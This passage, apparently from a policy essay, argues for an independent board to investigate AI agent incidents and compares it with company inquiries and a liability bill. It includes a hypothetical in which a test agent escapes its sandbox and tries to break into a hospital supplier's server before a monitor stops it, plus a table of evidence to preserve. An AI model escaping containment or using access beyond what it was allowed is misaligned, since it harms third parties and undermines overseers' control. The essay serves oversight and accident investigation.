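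Company-funded investigators can work quickly. The researchers at OpenAI published their findings about six weeks after the breach, and a new agency would be unlikely to match that. GovAI says such voluntary inquiries produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. A board could let these inquiries begin and take over the few cases where the investigators' access ran out.

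Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would rely on the courts instead. Their bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Hawley said companies would have "every incentive" to make their products safe, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Liability would also compensate victims, which a board can't do. But an engineer who might face prosecution has good reason to say nothing to investigators, even if their report assigns no blame. Congress could have both, as it does for air crashes, but it would have to settle in advance which of the board's records a court could use.

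The arguments against a board support a small board better than they support having none. Someone else has to order shutdowns, and most minor escapes need only a competent company and a brief report. But no alternative has both the power to demand evidence and independence from the developer and the regulator, and none would have a duty to keep the records afterward.

### A file for an investigator in 2036

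Suppose in December 2026 an AI agent in a hacking test finds a way out of its sandbox and tries to log in to a hospital supplier's server. The server rejects the password, a monitor stops the agent, and no harm is done. In 2036 a newer agent breaks into a hospital by what looks like the same method. An investigator wants to know whether the two events had the same cause, and why the first didn't serve as a warning.

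| What the board would have to preserve | What it could tell the investigator | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, and earlier versions saved during training | Whether the model still does this when run again, and when in training the behavior appeared | The developer, in encrypted form, with a spare key at the board |
| The training tasks and the rules for scoring them | Whether training had rewarded the behavior | The developer |
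| The software that runs the model, its settings and the type of chip | How to run the weights at all | The developer, with a copy at a national laboratory |
| The sandbox, with its tools, instructions, scorer and network settings | Why there was a way out | The developer, or the contractor that built the test |
| Complete logs, including blocked actions and messages between agents | What the agent did, and in what order | The developer, with a copy at the board |
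| The supplier's server logs, and copies of the web pages the agent read | Whether the developer's logs are complete | The supplier at first, then the board |
| Interviews with the engineers, and their messages from that week | What they knew, and why the test setup had seemed safe | The board |
| The developer's objections, the explanations the board rejected, and replies to its recommendations | Why the board reached its conclusions, and whether anyone acted on them | The board, in a public docket |

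The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA already recommends that companies keep much of the technical material, but following it is voluntary. In the table, the developer keeps the weights because a government store of dangerous models would attract thieves. The board could detect tampering by recording a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. It would also need a plan in case a developer went bankrupt, such as moving the files to the national laboratory before anyone sold or erased the computers.

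After ten years, the software may be the part most likely to fail. Weights are useless without programs that can read them, and those programs may not work on the chips of 2036. Laboratory staff would have to run the model every year or two and repair whatever had stopped working. Doing this for thousands of minor escapes would be too expensive, so the board might keep the full set for a few serious near misses each year and only the logs and a short report for the others.

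The board would have to collect the supplier's logs quickly, because companies routinely delete old ones and the supplier may not know that anything happened. Interviews are just as urgent, because by next year the engineer who set up the test may work somewhere else and remember that week differently. The model's weights can wait if the developer has kept them, since it can copy them next year as easily as today.
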